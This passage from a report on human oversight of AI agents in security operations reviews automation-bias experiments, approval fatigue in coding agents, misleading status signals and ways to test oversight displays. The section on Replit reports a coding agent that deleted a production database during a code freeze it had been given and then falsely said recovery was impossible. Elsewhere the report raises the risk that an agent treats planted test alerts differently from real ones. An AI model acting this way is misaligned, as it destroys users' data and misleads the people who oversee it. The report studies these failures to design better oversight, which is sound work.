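The experiment gives less support to the idea that a few good results make people careless. Some participants saw three correct suggestions first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience of a system strongly shaped later behaviour. The experiment also didn't test whether people catch rare errors after a long run of correct suggestions, because the initial run was only three and four of the next seven suggestions were wrong.

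A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not help either. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly, so a SOC can't use the time spent on a single review to tell whether it was good.

Security analysts may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. The survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to review the AI properly. Analysts do have that incentive, but a queue of alerts can also press them to review quickly.

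### The convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory to test whether seeing an agent's reasoning keeps people attentive. Each experiment had 60 participants, recruited through a university, with an average age of 21. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three missions of about half an hour each. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Messages from a commander gave participants the information they needed to spot the wrong suggestions, but they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

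One group of 20 saw only the agent's recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog on the current route. The third group saw both, plus how many hours ago the agent had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards only on the current route. In the second, it showed them on the proposed route too, and the reasons included how much weight the agent gave each hazard.

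| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
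| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, showing people the reason for each suggestion cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by about two-thirds, but also showing the age of the information undid most of that improvement. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight people had seen no reasons.

Wright and colleagues treat these wrong acceptances as complacency, but some may have come from confusion. Nobody told participants how to use the age of the information, and the researchers acknowledge that it could have been unclear whether a six-hour-old report of a sniper should count for less or was still the best information available. A SOC could easily create the same problem by showing "feed data: 6 hours old" beside a domain's reputation. "Feed last updated before this domain was registered" would be much more useful, because it explains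 to the operator why the lack of matches means nothing.

In the first experiment, the group that caught the most errors also trusted the agent least. A manager choosing between the displays by trust ratings would have picked the one that showed the age of the information, but people using it accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason.

In the second experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong suggestions they accepted. The fuller map seems to have helped more than the reasons did. Even people who saw no reasons accepted only 1.00 wrong suggestion on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. But they also rejected 3.75 right suggestions, compared with 0.85, and made fewer correct decisions overall (13.2 out of 18, compared with 14.1).

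Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong suggestion does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the average harm falls from about 33 to 14. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than those within each one. The agent was also wrong in a third of its suggestions, whereas SOC operators may see one error in hundreds of closures.

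### Levels of transparency in a missile game

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey of the University of Strathclyde tested more kinds of display in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They recruited 180 people online to play a game in which they shot down missiles heading for cities and ignored those that would miss. Moving clouds hid part of the screen. An aiming agent that was right 80% of the time could move the crosshair for the players, who could take over at any time.

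The researchers divided the displays into three levels: what the agent is doing, why it is doing it, and what it will do next. Each of six groups of 30 used one display, both with and without the aiming agent. These are the results without the agent, where the score is an F1 that combines how many threatening missiles people hit with how few shots they wasted on harmless ones:

| Level | Display | Change in score | Trust (out of 7) |
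|---|---|---|---|
| 1, what | Shapes marking threats and non-threats | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| 1, what | Numbers showing which missiles to target | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| 2, why | Squares sized by priority | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| 2, why | Paths of the missiles | +0.04 | 4.75 |
| 3, next | The agent's planned order of targets | −0.08 | 4.05 |
| 3, next | Graph of performance | +0.01 | 4.30 |

According to the paper's abstract, level 1 displays led to better performance and level 2 displays led to higher trust. The table supports the claim about trust, but one of the level 1 displays worsened performance, while both level 2 displays improved it. The choice of display within a level mattered at least as much as the level itself.

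When the aiming agent was on, people who saw its planned order of targets let it aim for longer than people who saw the shapes, the squares or the paths. They also trusted it more than the group with the shapes did. Yet this display had hurt people most when they played without the agent. Daronnat and colleagues conclude that trust changed independently of reliance, but the one significant difference they report in trust in the agent went in the same direction as reliance. A game with two-minute levels is very different from triage, but the result is another reason to test whether showing an agent's next steps helps people supervise it.

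### Ten agents and one operator

Attention also depends on how much an operator has to approve. Suppose ten agents each request 12 approvals an hour and the operator spends 30 seconds on each. Approvals then take 10 × 12 × 30 = 3,600 seconds, which is the whole hour and leaves no time to investigate anything.

In practice, the operator would fall behind, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

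wait = 30 seconds × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up.

| Agents | Operator's time used | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

An operator with a growing queue will probably spend less time on each request. At 10 seconds each, the reviews take only 20 minutes an hour, but 10 seconds is hardly enough to find out whether an account runs the payroll software.

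### What a 97% approval rate means

The best figures on approvals come from programming. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required users to approve every command and every file it wrote, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

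Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, but a high approval rate alone does not prove it. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but will catch about one of the dangerous ones.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less careful. The mix of requests may have changed too, since 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

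One way to test whether operators are paying attention is to insert an output that is known to be wrong. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is good evidence that people approve things they should not. But the testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these approvals. Some of the decline may also reflect who the testers were, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

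### Fewer and graver interruptions

Asking for fewer approvals is the best-supported remedy, though none of the evidence comes from security analysts. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the user's project freely, since the user can review and undo the edits. A classifier judges riskier actions, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. People caught only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so combining human approval with the classifier would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

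The classifier does worse on subtler mistakes. In an earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who does roughly this. He runs three or four sessions at once without prompts but reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

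These results show that software can replace many routine approvals, but not that people examine the remaining ones more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, but someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

If the ten agents paused only before changing something, as suggested earlier for phishing investigations, each might send one request an hour instead of 12. The operator could then spend three minutes on every request and still have half the hour free.

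### Sampling closed cases and deciding first

If software decides which cases reach a person, someone also has to check the ones that don't. The random samples recommended earlier do this, but they do little to keep reviewers attentive. In the 1,000-alert example, two of the 933 closures were attacks, so a reviewer could easily see hundreds of correct closures in a row.

Adding closures with failed checks would make errors more common, at one in 60 for that group instead of one in 467. The console should mix these with the randomly selected closures and not show reviewers which is which, so that they treat both the same. It still has to record which group each closure came from, so that the SOC can estimate the error rate from the random ones alone.

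Some evidence supports having reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's, as recommended earlier. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted the habit of anchoring on the first suggestion. Recording a verdict first also shows when the AI has changed a reviewer's mind. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) uses this design to count how often participants changed a correct assessment after wrong advice. They assessed 20 tissue slides alone and then with an AI.

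A SOC could also count how often analysts abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's verdict. If an analyst correctly marks an invoice email as phishing, then reads the agent's verdict and accepts its closure of the alert, the console has a record of the change. But deciding before seeing the verdict takes nearly as long as investigating the alert without the AI, so it is too slow for the whole queue.

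### Rotation and planted cases

The case for rotation is plausible but mostly indirect. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals from outside AI for systems that should keep people engaged by making them adapt to different tasks. The decline during Anthropic's coding sessions is a reason to try shorter review periods, unless it occurred only because faster testers got further.

Rotation could also preserve skills. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. An analyst who only reviews an agent's closures may similarly get worse at investigating alerts. A SOC could have everyone triage some alerts without the agent each week, though moving people between tasks takes time and can interrupt an investigation.

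Some researchers suggest "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. A SOC could plant wrong closures among the real ones, which would also make errors less rare. Adding 19 to the 933 closures would raise the share of errors from 0.2% to 2.2%. This might keep reviewers looking, but only if they cannot recognise the planted cases, and every planted case takes time away from a real one. (Planted errors are also useful for measuring oversight, as the section on testing explains.)

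### Three months of oversight work

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, but overseeing an AI can be somebody's job for years. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors ran statistics classes and reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week.

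The tutors could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive and doubted that it mattered. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had little contact with the students whose conversations they read and could not see whether their feedback changed anything.

In week nine, the researchers added five features to the interface, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, and an inbox for comments on the tutors' own feedback. They also changed the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback.

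Tutors liked the filter most for making the work less monotonous, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. The questionnaire results were less clear, though, as all but one tutor rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, while all but one rated the social side of the task the same or lower. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured the quality of the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught.

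A filter like this would suit a SOC as long as analysts also review a random sample, because the closures they find interesting may not be the ones that hide attacks. A sharing page would let an analyst ask whether anyone else has seen the agent treat a timeout as a clean result.

The new features did not resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their feedback mattered. The assistant's instructions changed only once in three months, which was too little for the tutors to judge their impact, and a better interface could not have made up for that. If analysts report faults in an agent, somebody has to fix those faults and tell the analysts what changed.

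The interface also could not give tutors a standard for a good answer. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show such disagreements and help people discuss them, but somebody in charge has to set the standard. In a SOC, a manager has to decide whether closing the invoice alert after a timeout would have been an error even if the email had turned out to be harmless. Without that decision, two equally attentive analysts could review the closure and reach opposite verdicts on the agent.

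## Checking that a status signal matches the state of the system

Many status indicators show only that a command was sent or that no alarm has arrived, but operators read them as the state of the system, so even an attentive operator can be misled. In a SOC, "account disabled" may mean only that the AI agent requested the change, and an empty queue may mean that alerts are no longer reaching it. Official inquiries documented the first mistake at a nuclear plant in 1979 and the second in a power company's control room in 2003.

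### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

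A light in the control room showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent and could not detect a stuck valve.

*Account of the Accident*, part of the Commission's report, describes several other signs of the leak:

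| What operators saw | What they inferred | What they did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light showed the valve's power was off | The valve had shut | Left the backup valve open | The valve was stuck open |
| The water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, was rising | The system had plenty of water | Cut back the emergency pumps and drained water off | Steam in the reactor was pushing water into the tank |
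| The drain pipe below the valve was hot | Heat remained from the valve's brief opening | Nothing | Coolant was still flowing through the pipe |
| There were more than six feet of water in the building's sump | The water came from an unknown source | Stopped the sump pumps | The water came from the open valve |

The pipe's temperature should have revealed the fault. One emergency procedure listed 200°F (93°C) as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). But a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time, so a high reading looked normal. The shift supervisor also expected the pipe to take a while to cool after the valve closed, so he used his belief that the valve was closed to explain a reading that contradicted it. SOC analysts can similarly come to regard a sandbox timeout as normal if it happens every day.

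More alarms might not have helped. About 100 went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

The operators finally closed the backup valve at 6:22 a.m. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the reactor core was above the water. The Commission could not establish who had thought of closing the valve. The idea may have come from someone who had not spent the night looking at the light. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve on a conference call, and one of the operators testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it. At another time, the same operator testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

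The light and the operators' training both contributed to the accident. The training had taught them to worry about overfilling the system, and the Commission blamed it for much of what followed. But the Commission also concluded that the accident would have been "little more than a minor inconvenience" if the operators had realised that the valve was open and had closed the backup valve.

### The silent alarm in the 2003 blackout

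On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. FirstEnergy, the Ohio power company at the centre of it, relied on a program that gave operators visual and audible signs of events on the grid (IT World Canada). That afternoon the program stopped working, and nothing in the control room showed that it had. The Register (2004) reports that the official inquiry listed this silent failure among the direct causes of the blackout.

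Three high-voltage lines then failed after touching trees. The operators received no alarm, did not know that the lines were out, and "took no action" that might have contained the damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The newspaper's *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the inquiry's final report concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. But without an alarm, the operators had no reason to cut power to part of a city.

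The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* records that one of the operators was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for more support, so they were not simply inattentive. But the company lacked an effective way to work out whether its grid could withstand further failures, which left the operators with little else to warn them once the alarms were gone.

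NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability body, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations rather than to the software. It gives "the alarm processor failed" as an example of an explanation that does not count as a cause. This is a fair point that applies to SOCs too, because monitoring software will eventually fail, and whether anybody notices depends on choices that a manager made months before.

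The missing alarms in Ohio were harder to question than the indicator light at Three Mile Island, because operators had nothing on the screen to doubt. A SOC console has the same weakness if its queue is empty both when an agent has crashed and when it has found nothing.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data. It then told him that he could not restore the database, but he did restore it.

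Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts, which include screenshots of the agent's messages. Some widely repeated details have no source except the agent:

| Detail | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | The agent, Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad | Well: Masad confirmed it publicly |
| The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent; SaaStr later repeated the figures | Fairly well: SaaStr knew its own data |
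| The agent "panicked" when queries returned nothing | The agent | Poorly: it is an explanation written after the event |
| Rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not recover the data | The agent | Wrong: Lemkin used it to recover the data |
| The agent lacked the documentation on rollback | Masad and SaaStr | Plausible, but the evidence is not public |

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* presents both the record count and the "panicked" explanation as the agent's own statements.

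The false claim about rollback could have done more harm than the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). But according to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025), a rollback included "any database changes". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged it.

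If Masad is right that the agent had no access to the relevant documentation, it should have answered "unknown" rather than "impossible". Nothing in its wording showed that it had not checked. An agent in a SOC could make the same mistake by reporting that an infected laptop has no usable backup, and staff might then wipe the machine.

The code freeze was misleading too. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was an instruction in a chat, and the agent could still write to the database. The valve at Three Mile Island had similarly stayed open after a command to close. Lemkin had also not realised that the preview version of his app used the same database as the live one.

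Masad responded on 20 July, in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces in part. He called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from production ones. The company would also make the agent search the documentation and add a mode for planning without making changes. NDTV's *AI Tool Deletes Startup's Code, Then Covers It Up. CEO Issues Apology* adds that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem. It did release the separate databases, at first in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

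Separating the databases is a good remedy for the deletion because it limits what the agent can do, regardless of its instructions. Having the agent search the documentation is a weaker remedy for the false claim. It makes the agent more likely to be right about rollback, but the user still has to rely on what the agent says.

Documentation also goes out of date. By 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explained that an ordinary rollback does not restore the production database, which needs a separate procedure. An agent relying on the 2025 text would now make the opposite mistake by promising that an ordinary rollback would restore it. The only way to be sure that a backup works is to restore it in an isolated environment and check the data.

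### Checking a web agent against the page

Software can compare an agent's claim with the state of the system before a person sees the claim. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on web agents that do repetitive tasks such as searching for flights. Their system runs a task many times, then uses the failed runs to write checks for the steps that tend to go wrong and the successful runs to write instructions for recovering.

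After the agent selects a one-way ticket, for example, the software takes a screenshot and asks GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether the page shows "one-way". If the answer is no, the agent tries the step again, up to three times. If the retries fail, the user gets a message explaining where the agent got stuck and why.

Across fifteen types of task, the success rates were:

| What the agent had besides the task | Success rate |
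|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.2% |
| The record of a successful run | 41.4% |
| A general plan | 48.6% |
| Checks without recovery instructions | 50.1% |
| Checks with recovery instructions | 70.1% |

The paper's main comparison is between 24.2% and 70.1%, but most of the improvement over a general plan came from telling the agent what to do when a check failed. Checks without these recovery instructions did hardly better than the plan. An accurate check that only detects the failure would still help an operator.

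Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether each run had succeeded, based on the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. A person audited 45 of these verdicts and agreed with 35. The published rates imply that the person counted 16 of the 45 runs as failures and that GPT-4o had passed four of those, so a console displaying its verdicts would show a quarter of the failed runs as successful. The audit did not cover the checks on individual steps, but they also relied on GPT-4o reading screenshots. A newer model would probably do better.

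Nine employees of a large company then looked at recordings of agent runs, along with the messages and workflows. Seven agreed that ReUseIt's messages helped them understand what the agent had done, and the other two were neutral. One said that, because the checks show where errors are likely, "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully". Relying on the checks in this way saves effort, but it is dangerous if a check is wrong. The study did not measure whether people noticed wrong checks.

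Liu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's claims against a combination of screenshots, browser logs and changes in the page's underlying structure, but they did not test this. The combination should catch more errors than screenshots alone, but all three signals come from the same page, which can be wrong. The message "account disabled" may mean only that the request was received. A failed attempt to sign in to the account would be better evidence.

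### Six checks for a green tile

Suppose a SOC's console has a green tile labelled "Triage agent: no issues found", and the software shows it whenever the agent has escalated nothing in the past hour. The tile looks the same whether the agent has investigated 400 alerts or crashed at the start of the hour. With six checks added, it might look like this, using invented figures:

```
Triage agent, 09:00 to 10:00         400 alerts received (queue)
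All expected checks finished         286 (tool records)
A check failed or found no record     12 (tool records)
Not examined                         102 (queue)
Newest event      mail 09:59   laptops 09:58   sign-ins 06:12
Last test         09:45, planted email flagged after 40 seconds
Alerts closed     agent reports 298, queue shows 297
```

The agent has still escalated nothing, but colouring this tile green would be misleading because the sign-in records stopped arriving nearly four hours ago and one alert the agent reported closing is still open.

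| Check, in order | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the source of every indicator | A number that comes only from the agent's own account | A little developer time and screen space |
| 2. Show "unknown" and "not checked" separately from "passed" | The 12 failed checks and 102 unexamined alerts | Staff time to deal with them |
| 3. Show the age of the data | The missing sign-in records | False warnings about quiet sources |
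| 4. Send regular test events | A break anywhere between the source and the screen | Extra agent runs, and care to keep tests out of real figures |
| 5. Compare self-reports with system records | The alert that is still open | Access to each system, and a rule for each kind of claim |
| 6. Raise an alarm when monitoring stops | A crashed agent or a frozen console | A separate system, and somebody to answer it |

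Naming the source of a status signal is the easiest check and should come first, because it determines how useful the other checks are. At Three Mile Island, a label reading "signal to close sent" would have been very easy to add. In the Magentic-UI study, the green ticks came from the agent's own account, and a label could have shown this. If a vendor cannot identify the source of an indicator, the SOC should treat the indicator as a self-report.

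Separating the categories is easy for the developer but gives the SOC more alerts to review. At three minutes each, the 12 alerts with failed checks would take 36 minutes, and the 102 unexamined ones more than five hours. These alerts needed review before, but the green tile hid them. The SOC can pay for more agent capacity, review only the alerts on important machines, or knowingly accept the risk. It should not merge the categories again just because analysts find yellow tiles annoying.

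Showing the age of the data needs a rule for when old becomes too old. Suppose a source sends an average of *r* events an hour at random times, and the console warns after *t* hours of silence. If the source is working properly, the expected number of false warnings is:

false warnings per day = 24*r* × e^(−*rt*)

For a source that sends 12 events an hour, a 30-minute limit on silence produces about five false warnings a week. A one-hour limit produces about one every year and a half, but a real failure goes unnoticed for half an hour longer. Sources also go quiet at night, so the limit should vary with the time of day. A source can avoid the problem by sending a short "still running" message every minute, though this proves only that the part sending the message works.

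A test event checks more of the route. The SOC sends a harmless imitation of an attack, such as a planted phishing email, and confirms that a warning appears on the operator's screen. A regular test alarm in FirstEnergy's control room would probably have exposed the alarm failure before the power lines began to fail. But each test checks only its own route, so a planted email will not reveal that sign-in records have stopped arriving.

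The number of extra agent runs depends on how often the SOC tests each route. Testing five routes every 15 minutes takes 480 runs a day, which adds 5% to the 9,600 daily alerts (400 an hour). A failure would last an average of 7.5 minutes before the next test. Hourly tests need only 120 runs a day, but the average rises to 30 minutes. The SOC should vary the tests and store their labels where the agent cannot read them, or the agent may handle tests differently from real alerts.

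Comparing the agent's report with system records will produce some false mismatches, because a system may record a change a minute or two after the agent makes it. The console should therefore wait before showing a mismatch. A hash chain can't replace this comparison, since it would preserve the agent's mistaken count unchanged. For high-stakes claims, such as "this backup cannot be restored", the SOC should require a test or a second source before anyone acts.

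The last check has to run outside the system it monitors, because the system cannot send an alert once it has stopped. A separate program can check for a test result every 15 minutes and phone the person on call if none has arrived. The tile also needs its own expiry time, so that it turns grey when nothing has refreshed it for a few minutes. Otherwise, a console that freezes at 10:00 will go on showing the 10:00 figures.

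Staff should be able to mute this alarm during maintenance, but the mute should end automatically and stay visible until it does. At Three Mile Island, two lights showed that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. The operators missed both lights for eight minutes, and a yellow maintenance tag was hanging over one of the lights.

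## Testing whether a display improves oversight

To test whether a display improves oversight, a SOC has to give operators cases with known answers, including some the AI got wrong, and compare those who have the display with those who don't. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran such a test for Microsoft with 167 security analysts. Those who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while those who worked without AI missed 17%.

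### The procedure

1. Take past cases with known answers. Two experienced people should agree on each answer, using everything the SOC learned later.
2. Include AI errors of several kinds, above all wrong closures, so that one easy case cannot decide the result.
3. Assign operators to displays at random. If people choose for themselves, the keenest will probably pick the new one.
4. Keep a condition without the display, in which operators get the same raw evidence.
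5. Record every decision, the time it took, the operator's confidence and the reason for any rejection.
6. Score the cases that the AI got right separately from those it got wrong.

Operators should see each case as it stood at the time. A threat feed that had no record of the invoice email's domain in November will probably list it by spring, so the test needs saved results from the original lookups.

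Operators' reasons help to show whether they found the fault or were lucky. An operator who reopens the invoice alert because the sender's name looks odd has not noticed the timeout. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as overseers. When the models rejected a wrong answer, they named the actual fault in 98% of cases, so they were not just rejecting everything.

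### Higher accuracy, more missed errors

Suppose operators review 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct output.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught (of 20) | 10 | 8 |
| AI errors missed | 10 | 12 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87% |
| Total cost | 10 × 10 + 8 = 108 | 12 × 10 + 1 = 121 |

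Display B has the higher accuracy because its users reject seven fewer correct outputs and miss only two more errors. But the two extra misses do more harm than seven false rejections would. B would be the better display only if a miss did less than 3.5 times as much harm as a false rejection.

Like the false trust measure, the result depends on how often the AI is wrong. Tests usually include far more errors than a real queue, because otherwise there would be too few to count. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, and operators caught the same share of errors and rejected the same share of correct outputs as before, the total would be 149 for A and about 72 for B, with each miss counted as ten false rejections. With that weighting, A is the better choice only if more than about 8% of outputs are wrong. A SOC should therefore recalculate the totals using the rates from the test and the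 share of errors in its own queue before it picks a display. The result is still an estimate, because people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Operators might miss errors because they can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because they can but are reluctant to reject the wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

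In signal detection theory, every output arouses some suspicion in the operator. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is how much suspicion the operator needs before rejecting an output. A positive *c* means the operator leans towards accepting.

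Let *H* be the share of AI errors that operators catch and *F* the share of correct outputs that they reject. *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Then:

- *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)
- *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | 10/20 = 50% | 8/20 = 40% |
| *F* | 8/80 = 10% | 1/80 = 1.25% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 | −0.25 + 2.24 = 1.99 |
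| Response bias, *c* | −½ (0 − 1.28) = 0.64 | −½ (−0.25 − 2.24) = 1.25 |

So people with display B are better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but they have to be much more suspicious of an output before they reject it. That suggests keeping B and getting its users to reject outputs more readily, perhaps by telling them the cost of a missed attack. If they rejected 10% of correct outputs, as A's users do, the formula predicts that they would catch about 15 of the 20 errors and the total cost would fall below 60.

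This prediction depends on a single false rejection. With three instead of one, B's sensitivity would be about 1.5. With none, the formula would give infinity, so researchers usually add a half to each count and one to each total before calculating the shares.

A test that measures only accuracy can miss a change in response bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before deciding the theme was present. People who had tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation, kept roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. They also took longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared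 with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that leaning towards accepting the AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. But a SOC where missed attacks are especially harmful may need its operators to reject that advice more often than would maximise accuracy.

### A trial with 167 security analysts

Bono's trial followed most of the procedure above. Each analyst classified 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, using screenshots, message files and attachments. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The first worked without AI on emails in random order. The second saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open its explanation, and the emails that the agent had flagged came first in the queue. The third had the same queue order but didn't know about the agent.

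The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. To make a wrongly cleared attack, he took a real phishing email, changed the verdict to harmless and attached an explanation that suited a similar harmless email. Each analyst got one wrongly cleared attack and one wrongly flagged harmless email.

| Emails, by the agent's verdict | Matched the agent: saw its verdicts | Matched the agent: no AI |
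|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. When the agent cleared an email, the analysts who saw its verdict were much more likely to clear it too, whether or not it was an attack.

The table allows a rough calculation of sensitivity and response bias on the cleared emails, with "malicious" counted as a rejection of the agent's verdict. Sensitivity was 1.34 without AI and 1.18 with the verdicts, while response bias rose from −0.28 to 0.49. The verdicts apparently had little effect on analysts' ability to recognise an attack, but made them much more reluctant to call a cleared email malicious.

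On the 20 emails that the agent had cleared, analysts who saw its verdicts each raised about four fewer false alarms than the group without AI, but missed 0.29 more attacks on average. The group without AI therefore did better if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared has little benefit, because the analysts mostly agree with it. But analysts working without AI caught 83% of the attacks among those emails. The results are at least as good an argument for having people review a sample of closures without seeing the agent's verdict, as earlier sections recommended.

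The paper's headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. That figure assumes that nobody reviews the emails the agent clears and the agent makes no errors. If the agent caught 80% of attacks, 80% of its flags were right and 20% of emails were malicious, the figure would be 3.1. This is still a large gain, mostly from having fewer emails to read.

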